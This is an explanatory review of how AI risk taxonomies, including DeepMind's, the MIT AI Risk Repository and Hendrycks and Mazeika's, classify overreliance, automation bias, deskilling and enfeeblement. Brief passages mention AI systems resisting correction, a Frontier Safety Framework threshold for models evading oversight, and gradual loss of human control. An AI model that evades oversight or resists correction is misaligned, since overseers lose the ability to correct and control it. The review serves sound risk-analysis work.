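# Overreliance and loss of human agency in AI risk taxonomies

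## What overreliance, automation bias and enfeeblement mean, and how risk taxonomies sort them

Overreliance means trusting or depending on an AI system more than its reliability in the task warrants. It is one of several harms that come from ordinary, willing use. People stop checking what a system produces, lose skills they no longer practise, and let machines make decisions they used to make themselves. These harms can occur without an attacker, and often without a malfunction. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much these harms matter. Some see a problem in how one person works with one tool, while others see a way humanity could lose the ability to run its own affairs.

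Most broad lists of AI risks include overreliance and loss of human agency, but they categorize them differently. Google DeepMind researchers, MIT's *The AI risk repository* (2024), the International AI Safety Report, the EU AI Act, and official bodies at the United Nations, in the United States and in China have all classified AI risks or set rules about them. Comparing their approaches requires a few terms.

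### From one wrong turn to a lost skill

Automation bias is the human tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a driver might turn left because the satellite navigation says to, despite a "no entry" sign at the corner. Some authors use the term more loosely. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs, which makes it almost a synonym of overreliance. The two are worth distinguishing because automation bias operates at the moment of a decision, with the contrary evidence in view, whereas overreliance is a mismatch between trust and reliability that can last for years before it causes any harm.

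The same driver no longer plans routes at all. Psychologists call leaving a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. It is harmless in itself, and anyone who writes a shopping list does it. But skills tend to fade without practice. If after some years the driver cannot find the way across their home city without a phone, that is deskilling, the loss of a skill because people no longer practise the task unaided. Deskilling can also happen to a profession. If newer taxi drivers never learn the streets, the trade loses that skill even if no individual driver has forgotten anything.

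Loss of human agency means that people are less able to make and carry out their own decisions because AI systems make or steer them. It often accompanies deskilling but can occur without it, as when a courier knows every shortcut but the employer insists on the route on the screen.

Enfeeblement is the society-wide form of the harm, in which humanity loses the competence or the will to run its affairs without AI. In the driving example, it would begin to look like a country where nobody can find the way unaided, publishers have stopped printing maps and road authorities have taken down the signs. A lost driver there could not get directions from a passer-by, who would not know the way either.

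None of these steps leads automatically to the next. People can offload a task for decades and keep the skill with occasional practice, and an invented example can't establish how much skill real drivers lose. The later steps also don't depend on the machine being wrong. A driver who trusts a nearly perfect device is not over-relying on it, by the definition above, but can still lose the skill. As navigation improves, drivers follow fewer wrong turns but have less reason to look at a map. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates risks in which a model fails at something people want from risks in which it succeeds at something they do not want. Automation bias fits the first category, but deskilling fits neither very well, since it can follow when a model succeeds at what its users asked for.

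### Where the word "enfeeblement" comes from

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, June 2020) has a section on "human enfeeblement". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards that could contribute to existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide AI risks, does not use the word but describes people gradually handing control to AI systems.

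These authors do not all mean quite the same thing by enfeeblement. Critch and Krueger use the term for people becoming physically or mentally weaker through the assistance or interference of AI systems. They class this as a hazardous social condition, a state of society that makes some other catastrophe more likely, because weakened people and institutions may mismanage dangerous technologies they have inherited. As a safeguard, they propose continuing to measure abilities such as literacy, numeracy, attention span and working memory, so that people would notice a decline.

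Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with self-government. In their account, people increasingly delegate important functions to machines, know-how erodes, and humanity becomes completely dependent on machines. Competition drives this process because organisations voluntarily cede control to keep up, automation displaces workers who then struggle to re-enter their industries, and people have little incentive to acquire knowledge or skills.

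Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *TASRA*, discussed that loss of incentive in an interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours soon after publishing *Human Compatible* in 2019. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because everything would fall apart if they did not. Once that need disappears, he thinks, the culture that rewards learning might decay very rapidly unless people take steps to preserve it. A definition of enfeeblement therefore has to include losing the will to run things as well as the competence to do so.

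The evidence for this is thin. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves call the hazard speculative. Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that much of the research on how internet and media technology affects health was observational, which made it hard to draw clear policy advice from it.

### Why the sorting principle decides where the harm goes

A risk taxonomy sorts risks into named categories by a stated principle, such as cause, type of harm or who suffers it. Critch and Russell argue that a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, in their example, would cover every risk but do neither. Many principles meet their standard, and Chin, surveying overviews of catastrophic AI risk, judged their coverage and categories to be fairly subjective. The choice of principle especially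 affects how a taxonomy treats slow harms that people choose for themselves.

Take sorting by cause. Critch and Russell classify risks by accountability, through a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. Their scheme starts from harm to a whole society, so the single wrong turn never enters it. A country that has forgotten how to navigate does, and it could land in any of four categories:

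- "diffusion of responsibility", if many firms built the devices and none is primarily accountable;
- "bigger than expected", if one firm built them and expected no major effect on society;
- "worse than expected", if the firm expected a major effect but no substantial danger;
- "willful indifference", if the firm foresaw the danger and sold the devices anyway, without intending harm.

The drivers' experience is identical in all four categories. The categories differ in how many makers there were and what the makers expected, and the drivers' own choices don't affect which category applies.

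Sorting risks by cause can also leave a harm without a clear category. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave enfeeblement its own entry in 2022. A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the main sources of catastrophic risk into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. To place enfeeblement in that scheme, a reader must first decide what would cause it. The competitive pressure described in the 2022 account suggests the AI race, but a reader who thinks people would become dependent on AI without any race would find no obvious category for it.

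Sorting risks by type of harm avoids this difficulty but raises another, because dependence on AI could be either a harm or a source of harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), based on 86 papers, separates 13 categories of large-scale harm to society from 50 contributing sources. Dependence is a harm in itself if people value being able to manage on their own, and a source of harm if it matters only when the systems they rely on fail. Critch and Krueger lean towards the latter view, since they focus on human extinction and deliberately exclude futures in which people survive but do not flourish. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reduced flourishing as part of the harm.

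Chin distinguishes consequences that stay mostly with the people involved in an activity from those that spill over onto others. When drivers rely on navigation devices, their own sense of direction fades, but maps and signs also disappear, which affects people who never owned a device. Sorting by who is harmed therefore splits one gradual development into an entry about users and another about society, and the scheme need not connect them.

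Legislators can also sort risks by what they can require and of whom. Laux and Ruschemeier examine the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias. Providers are the bodies that develop a system or place it on the market, and high-risk systems are those in listed sensitive uses or products. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Deskilling is even harder to express as a legal duty, because a driver may lose a skill over twenty years of choosing to use devices that all worked as advertised, with no single sale causing the loss.

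### Four questions to put to every framework

Frameworks built on such different principles need common questions before anyone can compare them. Four will do:

1. Whom does the framework count as harmed?
2. Over what time does the harm develop?
3. By what causal path does it come about?
4. How do the framework's makers express severity: as a score, a legal tier, a threshold, or not at all?

Critch and Russell distinguish harm on the scale of individuals from harm on the scale of a society, and count harms to individuals as societal when they are sufficiently widespread. This rule considers how many people are harmed, but not whether the society can recover. A million drivers who have lost their sense of direction have suffered a large harm, but they can relearn as long as maps exist and somebody can still teach them. The society loses its means of recovery once the maps and the teachers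 are gone.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a formula that helps here:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

The equation is meant to be notional, with the multiplication sign standing only for interaction, so it isn't suited to calculation. In the driving example, the hazard is a satellite failure. Lost skill doesn't make that failure more frequent, but it leaves people more vulnerable when it happens and, if the loss is widespread, less able to cope afterwards. When people have almost no ability to cope, the harm becomes a civilization-scale risk, one that would affect humanity or a whole society at once and might be irreversible.

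How quickly a harm develops matters because people find slow harms hard to notice. Critch and Russell compare them to lead in food: the amount in any one meal is imperceptible, but the accumulated damage to mental health could become widespread enough to break down institutions. Chin lists gradual loss of control over AI separately from sudden loss of control, arguing that it has a distinct combination of characteristics and that people increasingly see it as a credible catastrophic threat.

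Cases in which people lose control of AI can have similar outcomes but different causes. An AI system may resist the people trying to correct it, or people may stop overseeing AI systems without any system resisting them, which is passive loss of control. In a story by Critch and Russell, managers automate their own jobs, firms that keep human workers fall behind, and automated companies eventually supply so many basic needs that nobody can stop them. Every early step benefits the people who take it. Chin observes that writers often categorise AI risks as either accident or misuse, but a series of sensible decisions to delegate does not obviously fit either category.

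Severity is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, and likelihood is how probable it is. The standard definition of risk, which Chin adopts, involves both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrong turn causes one unit of harm and has a 90% chance of happening, while a nationwide loss of navigation skill causes 900 units and has a 0.1% chance. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives 0.9 in each case, so the two would rank equally on that measure alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika would resist that ranking if the national loss were permanent and grave enough to count as existential, because they argue that such a failure "cannot be tolerated even once".

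A threshold is also hard to apply to slow harms. The definition of catastrophic risk that Chin uses gives two examples, several million deaths and severe disruption to the global social and political order. If a population gradually forgets how to do things, there may be no deaths that anyone could attribute to the forgetting. Whether it counted as a catastrophe would then depend on the severity of the disruption, for which the definition gives no figure.

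## DeepMind's sociotechnical taxonomy: overreliance as a harm to personal autonomy

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published three taxonomies of the risks of language models and other generative AI. Each divided the risks into six areas, and all three included overreliance. In 2021 the word meant misplaced trust in a chatbot that seems human, but by 2023 it meant a dependence that could erode a person's own abilities.

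### Misplaced trust in a chatbot that seems human

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks of the large text-generating systems behind modern chatbots. Its fifth area, "human-computer interaction harms", covered three risks of systems that converse with users. Users may rely on such a system too much, or use it unsafely, because it seems human. The system may exploit their trust to obtain private information. It may also reinforce stereotypes, for instance when a company presents its assistant as a woman.

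Overreliance starts with language, which people associate with other people. Users who meet a fluent chatbot may infer that it also has empathy, a stable identity or the ability to reason, and so overestimate what it can do. This can happen even when users know the chatbot isn't human, and Weidinger and colleagues cite 2012 work by Kim and Sundar on "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which such users still respond socially to a human-like chatbot.

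To illustrate the risk, DeepMind's researchers invented an exchange in which an anxious user asks for therapy and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified practitioner. They also worried that users who trust a chatbot blindly would give up effective control, so that its factual mistakes would do harm that proper oversight could have prevented. This is a loss of human agency on a small scale. The harm can occur within a single conversation and falls on the user, and in the case of blind trust it depends on the model being wrong.

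The entry does not mention skills, which came up instead in the sixth area, on automation, access and the environment. There, Weidinger and colleagues considered workers whose employers reduce their jobs to watching a language system for errors. Such jobs offer little chance to develop skills and may also reduce workers' autonomy. So from the start, DeepMind's researchers listed excessive trust in a chatbot under one area and the nearest thing to deskilling under another.

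A year later, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) published a shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which kept the 21 risks and six areas. MIT's researchers later adapted the scheme for their risk repository. The 2022 paper separated "observed" risks, for which there was already evidence from language models, from "anticipated" ones, judged likely enough to deserve attention. In the interaction area, only stereotypes counted as observed. Overreliance, manipulation and the loss of private information were anticipated. It also noted that better models could make users more likely to believe false answers in some tasks, because they give good answers in others.

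These judgements predate ChatGPT. The 2021 group worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and said there was little research on how people interact with powerful language systems. They also left out risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, so enfeeblement, as Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it, was largely outside their scope.

### How overreliance became a harm to autonomy

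By 2023 the group had turned from listing risks to asking whether anyone could test for them. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, merged earlier taxonomies, including their own, into one list of six harm areas:

- representation and toxicity harms, such as stereotyped or hateful output;
- misinformation harms, where false or misleading output gives people false beliefs;
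- information and safety harms, such as leaks of private or hazardous information;
- malicious use, such as fraud;
- human autonomy and integrity harms, where AI systems compromise human agency or circumvent meaningful human control;
- socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as greater inequality or worse jobs.

The taxonomy no longer has an interaction area. Stereotypes moved to the first area, while manipulation and overreliance moved to the fifth, which has four sub-categories. "Violation of personal integrity" means using somebody's identity or likeness without consent. "Persuasion and manipulation" means exploiting people's trust, or pushing them to act against their will. "Misappropriation and exploitation" means using people's content or data without consent or fair payment. The remaining sub-category is overreliance, which the appendix defines as "causing people to become emotionally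 or materially dependent on the model". Its example is skill atrophy from excessive use, such as weaker critical thinking.

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues marked that example of overreliance as hypothetical. They gave a real case for each of the other three sub-categories in the group, such as a company using an artist's work for training without consent.

The 2023 entry's definition also differs from the usual one in not mentioning reliability, so it covers someone who depends on an excellent model. The entry describes dependence, with deskilling as its example, and arguably leaves out someone who believes one bad answer and never uses the model again, a case that belongs under misinformation.

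Dependence differs from the other three harms because people who rely on a chatbot usually chose to, while a person shown in a fake video or an artist whose work is used without permission did not consent. Dependence is arguably still a harm to autonomy, because a series of free choices can leave a person less able to choose later. But this classification directs attention to what a model does to an individual. It leaves no obvious room for the competitive pressure Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, which does not require any individual user to be psychologically dependent.

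The area's definition mentions "meaningful human control", which a reader could stretch to cover a society that has stopped overseeing its machines, but none of the four sub-categories addresses this. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an update by much the same team, dropped the phrase and redefined the area as harm to human agency or self-determination, or the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities. It also widened the socioeconomic area to include negative impacts on society in general. Under the 2024 wording, a country's loss of a skill fits the socioeconomic area at least as well as the autonomy one.

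*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that other researchers also discuss overreliance as a problem for individuals, along with emotional dependency and delays in seeking help. They discuss stereotyping and the decay of social connection at the societal level. Researchers who study human-like chatbots naturally focus on the person chatting, so the review is weak evidence about how researchers in general see the harm.

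### Taking overreliance through the three layers of evaluation

The 2023 taxonomy was a preliminary to the main proposal, a three-layer method for evaluating AI systems. The method draws on safety engineering, where engineers once tested each component separately and added up the results. That works poorly when people and software interact freely, because accidents can arise from the interaction even if every component works as intended. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the same is true of generative AI, and that context determines whether a capability causes harm.

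Each layer adds context. Capability evaluation tests the AI system and its technical parts. Human-interaction evaluation studies people using the system. Systemic-impact evaluation looks at the institutions, economy or natural environment around it. With misinformation, for example, evaluators would ask whether the system produces false statements, then whether people believe them, then whether public trust in the media suffers. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

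Weidinger and colleagues do not analyze overreliance at each layer in the same way, but the missing steps are easy to fill in. Suppose a company sells an assistant that writes code.

At the capability layer, evaluators would measure how often the code is wrong, whether the assistant indicates when it is unsure, and whether it talks about itself as if it were a person. The results would show how much users should trust the assistant but not how much they actually do, because testing at this layer doesn't involve users.

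At the human-interaction layer, evaluators would bring in programmers, plant errors in a coding assistant's suggestions and count how many of those errors the programmers accept. If the assistant is right 70% of the time and the programmers accept almost everything, they are over-relying on it. Weidinger and colleagues say researchers can study overreliance at this layer with controlled experiments.

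Deskilling takes longer to test. Researchers would have to measure how well the programmers fix faults unaided before they receive the assistant and again about a year later, and compare them with a similar group working without it. Weidinger and colleagues recommend following people over time to detect effects that appear only after long or frequent use. They also cite studies of a platform where people learned the board game Go from an AI teacher. Researchers found that the players' skill and style changed after the sessions. The teacher was meant to improve people's play, so the studies are not evidence of atrophy, but the same method could detect a decline.

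At the systemic layer, evaluators would ask whether firms still train beginners, how many people in the country can repair important software without AI, and how long services would be down if the assistants failed. Weidinger and colleagues list pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations as methods for this layer.

Only evaluation at this third layer could detect a society-wide loss of skill. An experiment that tests programmers before and after they adopt the assistant will miss the beginners who never learned to work without one, because they had no skill to lose. It also needs a comparison group, which disappears once nearly everybody uses an assistant. A study could then find no difference between heavy and light users even if the whole profession has lost skill. Weidinger and colleagues add that some harms are too small to detect in individual interactions and become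 noticeable only across a whole system. Trust may be partly systemic too, since people may trust a system more when their friends and colleagues all use it.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in layer three. A pilot may mislead because it cannot reproduce the effects of mass adoption. Assessments made after a release cannot easily isolate the cause of a change, and they come too late to prevent the harm or to avoid getting stuck with a harmful technology. Forecasts depend heavily on assumptions. For a slow harm, lateness is probably the worst of these problems. The regular measurement of human abilities that Critch and Krueger proposed would count as systemic evaluation in this scheme, and it would at least start before those abilities declined.

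Weidinger and colleagues give AI developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and application makers the main responsibility for studying users. Governments and other third parties are often best placed to study systemic effects, because they have public data and a duty to think about the long term. A developer could therefore fulfill its main responsibilities under the scheme without finding out whether a profession was losing its skills. That work would fall to others, and the scheme includes no way to make them do it.

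### What the survey of existing tests found

How much of this testing was anyone doing? The 2023 authors and their reviewers collected every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023, provided that somebody had already applied it to a generative AI system. They then coded each one by harm area, type of output and layer. In a summary for the company's website, Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, gave the shares by layer:

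| Layer | Share of evaluations | What it could show about overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 85.6% | How reliable the system is |
| Human interaction | 9.1% | Whether users trust it too much or lose skill |
| Systemic impact | 5.3% | Whether a profession or society has lost the skill |

About one in seven evaluations covered anything beyond the model, and about one in nineteen belonged to the layer that could detect a society-wide loss.

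Weidinger and colleagues found especially few tests in three areas: human autonomy and integrity harms, information and safety harms, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Representation harms had 83 evaluations, but even that figure overstates the coverage, because 17% of them tested for bias by looking at links between occupations and two genders, and few considered traits such as age or religion. A count of tests for autonomy harms could also overstate how well dependence is covered, because it would include tests of manipulation.

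Rauh and colleagues repeated the exercise more systematically in 2024. They searched academic databases and the websites of policy organisations for work published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and reviewed more than 200 evaluations. Autonomy harms were still among the least covered. However, tests for autonomy and socioeconomic harms were more likely than tests for other risks to be at the two upper layers, where autonomy harms can be detected.

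Both surveys count only tests of generative AI, so they leave out earlier research on how people over-trust other automated systems. Researchers may know much more about this tendency than the gap in generative AI testing suggests. Rauh and colleagues also searched only for publications in English.

The imbalance has a practical explanation. An automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, is cheap to rerun on every new version of a model. Developers also tend to publish capability results when they announce a model. Studies with human participants cost more, take longer, and require skills in experimental design and ethical review that some AI developers lack. Rauh and colleagues discuss using AI models as evaluators as one remedy, but they note that this mostly helps with unsafe output. It would do little for overreliance, because detecting overreliance requires human participants.

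Researchers have since proposed ways to fill the gap. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) suggests building tests around realistic interaction scenarios and measuring the effect on the people involved. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on transport, aerospace and drug safety to argue that metrics must apply to real-world performance. The percentages above describe the field in late 2023 and may not hold today.

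### Why the taxonomy has no ranking by severity

DeepMind's taxonomies do not rank harms by severity. The labels "observed" and "anticipated" indicate how much evidence there is for each harm. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues explicitly said that the more abstract economic and environmental risks were no less pressing than the others.

Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 paper gives no direct reason for leaving severity out, though some of its arguments could serve as one. The most obvious is that they present the taxonomy as a basis for mapping evaluations, not as a new contribution, and a map can show where tests are missing without showing which harms are worst. But they also want people to fill the gaps, and nobody can fill them all at once. Without some view of severity, a reader cannot tell whether 83 tests of representation harms and a handful for autonomy is a sensible allocation of effort.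 Their suggestion that evaluators of general-purpose systems might begin with high-risk applications relies on a judgement of severity that the taxonomy does not supply.

Weidinger and colleagues also hold that evaluation always involves value judgements, and that decisions about what is "safe enough" need a legitimate process, such as an expert group, a democratic institution or a fair deliberation that includes the people affected. This is a good reason for a company's research team not to decide by itself how much national deskilling is acceptable, but a weaker reason not to describe severity. The team could have recorded how many people each harm might affect and whether they could recover, and left the decision about acceptable levels to others. Choosing six harm areas was also a value judgement, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend documenting such choices.

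Their point about context is stronger. They observe that factual errors may matter more in a news application than in a creative writing tool, so the same test result could be acceptable in one and not in the other. The harm from lost skills also depends on context. Forgetting how to write code unaided matters far more for people who maintain a power grid than for hobbyists. A single severity score for "overreliance" would average over cases that have little in common. This is a reason not to score the category as a whole, though particular cases within it could still be scored.

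In 2024, Rauh and colleagues made the team's position more explicit, saying that reducing harm requires well-grounded measurement of its severity and likelihood, and that this calls for evaluation. On this view, evaluators have to measure severity, so a taxonomy written beforehand cannot include it. The position is coherent, but it makes overreliance easy to neglect. Overreliance has no severity rating because few people have tested for it, and without a rating it is harder to argue that they should.

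### A threshold for manipulation and none for dependence

The three taxonomies are now mainly of historical interest as a record of DeepMind's thinking, though other researchers have used their categories to classify recorded AI incidents. DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report on assistants that act on a user's behalf, also covers dependence and trust. The company sets thresholds for its own models in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024.

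The framework is a set of protocols for severe risks from the most capable models. It is built mainly around "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless DeepMind takes protective measures. To define a level, DeepMind works out how a model could cause severe harm and then identifies the minimum capabilities it would need. When tests suggest that a model is approaching a level, the company assesses the risk and draws up a response.

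In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), dated 17 April 2026, covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for machine-learning research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). It has no threshold for overreliance, emotional dependence or loss of skill.

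The 2023 taxonomy listed manipulation and overreliance together, but DeepMind has since separated them. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe harm. DeepMind calls the level exploratory and treats it as misuse, in which somebody uses the model to do harm. That might include a person exploiting users' attachment to a chatbot, but it would not include users becoming dependent on a product that works as its maker intended.

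Research on manipulation has also moved up to the human-interaction layer, where the 2023 paper found few evaluations. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to no AI, an AI without explicit instructions to steer them, or an AI with such instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and tested behaviour. A similar design could measure overreliance, although a study of lost skills would have to test participants again months later.

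The framework's combined fourth domain comes closer to civilization-scale risk because it covers capabilities that might reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. A model reaches the domain's lower threshold if it could significantly undermine human control by understanding its situation and evading oversight. Passive loss of control involves no such evasion, so it would not trigger that threshold.

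Google DeepMind says it chose the four domains because its early research suggested that significant or severe risks were most likely to arise there. This is the closest it has come to ranking the harms in its old taxonomy, and overreliance is not among the four. The omission doesn't mean that DeepMind thinks overreliance is harmless, since it leaves other risks to Google's wider safety practices and says it keeps looking for new domains.

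One reason may be that pre-release model tests are poorly suited to assessing this harm. Overreliance requires no minimum capability, because people can trust even a poor model too much, and the poorer the model, the larger the gap between their trust and its ability. Deskilling suits such tests a little better, since people will hand over more work to a more capable system. But how much skill they lose depends on how many of them use it, for how long, and whether they still practise, which these tests don't measure.

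The speed of a harm may matter as well. Google DeepMind argues against protecting a manipulative model from theft with measures that would hinder innovation, partly because the harm happens more slowly and partly because society might be able to defend itself. This is plausible for manipulation, because people who learn of a campaign can respond to it. Slowness is less reassuring when people lose skills, because they may not notice the loss until nobody is left who can teach those skills.

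## The MIT AI Risk Repository: two categories under human-computer interaction

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy as the starting point for a much larger one. Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and eight colleagues collected existing lists of AI risks, copied the risks into a database, and sorted them into a common scheme. They released the database in August 2024 and described an expanded version, with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, in *The AI risk repository* (*Patterns*, 2026).

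The scheme lists overreliance and loss of human agency as separate entries under "human-computer interaction". MIT now also uses the scheme's categories to organise its records of AI incidents and policies. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) calls the scheme a "shared backbone" for these datasets.

### How MIT built the database

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that combined terms for AI, risk, and frameworks or reviews. This search, citation searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from their decisions and shows them the most promising records first. One paper they already considered essential stayed thousands of places down the queue, which they attribute to a bug. They switched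 the software to a different model and found the paper within two records. They stopped screening after 7,945 records, when relevant ones were no longer appearing, and left the other 9,343 unread. They then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43.

Between May 2024 and December 2025, people recommended another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31. The fourth version of the database added the last nine. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), these nine include a British government paper on frontier AI and Chin's work on catastrophic risk, both of which bear on loss of human agency.

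Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about a single category of risk, a single sector or a very specific tool, as well as anything not in English. A study of automation bias among radiologists, however good it was, would be excluded because it covers a single risk and a single sector. The database therefore shows which harms people include when they write broad lists, but it contains little of what researchers have discovered about any one harm, such as overreliance.

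The team sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers start with an existing framework and repeatedly revise its categories to accommodate whatever doesn't fit. They started with DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy because it was highly cited and unusually comprehensive. One team member sorted 100 risks, revised the scheme with colleagues, sorted another 100, revised it again, and then sorted the remaining 577 risks in the first version of the database.

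Most of the risks that did not fit DeepMind's six areas concerned AI systems that fail or misbehave, security weaknesses, competition between developers, and poor governance. The team added a seventh domain, on AI system safety, and the final taxonomy had 24 subdomains. They classified 1,506 of the 1,725 risks, or 87%. The rest lacked detail or did not meet their definition of a risk.

DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy had no separate entry for loss of human agency. When a risk fit one of DeepMind's areas but none of its subcategories, the MIT team created or renamed a subcategory within that area, which is probably how loss of agency was placed under human-computer interaction. The second draft of the scheme included "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning". The third draft changed this label to "Loss of human agency and autonomy", which doesn't mention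 skills. The team's general reason for changing labels was to cover systems other than language models, which doesn't explain why it dropped skills.

The heading "human-computer interaction" suited DeepMind's original entries, which were about chatbot users, and MIT kept it even though DeepMind's researchers had since dropped it. It is an odd heading for the risk that a society stops making its own decisions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an existing framework creates a particular "lens" for viewing each risk.

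### What the two definitions cover

The two categories are 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", and 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy". Each has a short definition, which also appears on the project's website, and a longer description in a supplement to the paper.

The short definition of overreliance covers users who trust AI systems, rely on them or treat them as human. They may become emotionally or materially dependent on the systems, or form inappropriate relationships with them. Malicious actors may exploit users' trust, and users may turn to AI when it is unsuitable, such as in a medical emergency. Under the definition, overreliance can also compromise autonomy and weaken social ties.

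This category covers harms that have little in common except that they involve trust. The harm may take minutes, as when a patient follows bad advice in an emergency, or years, as when a person withdraws from friends in favour of a chatbot. Like DeepMind's 2023 entry, the short definition leaves out reliability. The longer description is closer to the usual meaning of overreliance because it mentions people trusting systems "beyond their actual capabilities".

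Under MIT's definition, people can lose agency by delegating key decisions to AI systems, or when the systems make decisions that reduce human control and autonomy. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

These outcomes need not occur together. If software starts setting an employee's shifts, the employee may feel disempowered without having delegated anything or lost any skill. Someone who happily lets an assistant make every decision may lose skills but not feel disempowered. MIT's use of "enfeebled" is closer to Critch and Krueger's than to Hendrycks and Mazeika's.

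Both short definitions describe harm to individuals. The feelings and fulfilling lives they mention belong to individuals, though "humans" could in principle mean humanity. Neither mentions professions, institutions or whether a society could recover.

The longer description of 5.2 is broader than the short definition because it includes effects on society. According to the description, which cites Hendrycks and Mazeika, organisations may hand control to AI systems to stay competitive or cut costs. If enough do, many people could lose their jobs and the general population could feel increasingly helpless. The description does not extend to a society that can no longer run its affairs or regain the ability to do so.

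Deskilling can appear in either category, depending on how the original source described it. MIT's longer description of 5.2 suggests that people who leave creative and analytical work to AI may become worse at thinking critically and solving problems alone. But DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy used weaker critical thinking as its example of overreliance, and MIT's coders listed that taxonomy under 5.1 and not 5.2.

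### How often the harms appear, and what causes them

Overreliance accounts for 4% of the risks that MIT sorted, and loss of human agency for 3%. The published percentages are consistent with about 60 and 46 risks respectively. Overreliance appears in 33% of the frameworks and loss of agency in 34%.

Slattery and colleagues' breakdown by document lists 24 frameworks under overreliance and 25 under loss of agency, but only 11 under both. As MIT's coders read them, most frameworks that include one of these harms omit the other. The 24 frameworks include three successive versions of DeepMind's taxonomy, so they do not represent 24 independent judgements that overreliance deserves an entry.

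These figures measure how much attention a harm gets, which is a poor guide to how severe it is. A harm may appear in many lists because it is serious, because it is easy to describe, or because researchers borrow from earlier lists.

A separate scheme, which MIT calls the Causal Taxonomy, records how each risk comes about. The team adapted it from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Coders answer three questions about each risk:

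- Entity: does the source blame a human decision, an AI system's decision, or something else?
- Intent: is the harm an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does it occur before or after people start using the system?

Each question has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or fit more than one answer. Coders record what the source presents as the cause, without trying to establish whether it is right. The results for the two harms differ considerably:

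| Causal coding | Overreliance (5.1) | Loss of human agency (5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: human | 45% | 26% |
| Entity: AI | 23% | 24% |
| Entity: other | 32% | 50% |
| Intent: intentional | 12% | 13% |
| Intent: unintentional | 58% | 39% |
| Intent: other | 30% | 48% |
| Timing: before deployment | 0% | 0% |
| Timing: after deployment | 88% | 67% |
| Timing: other | 12% | 33% |

For overreliance, the most common combination of entity and intent is an unintended result of human decisions, at 38%. For loss of agency (5.2), it is "other" for both entity and intent, at 35%. Half of the risks under 5.2 have no clear human or AI cause, a larger share than in any other subdomain. By contrast, sources attribute 87% of the risks under false or misleading information to AI, and 81% of those under fraud and scams to humans. Slattery and colleagues suggest that writers disagree more about the causes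 of overreliance and loss of agency, or that these harms are more complex.

Both explanations are plausible, but the coding doesn't distinguish between them. "Other" includes risks that arise from the interaction between people and AI as well as risks whose cause is unclear in the source document. When a driver's sense of direction fades, the driver's choices and the device both contribute, so "other" is a sensible code, but a vague sentence about AI eroding autonomy would also receive it.

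The "human" label is just as broad. It could mean a user who trusts a chatbot, a manager who requires staff to follow its advice, or a developer who made it sound like a friend. Competition between firms has no entry of its own, although Hendrycks and Mazeika consider it a driver of enfeeblement.

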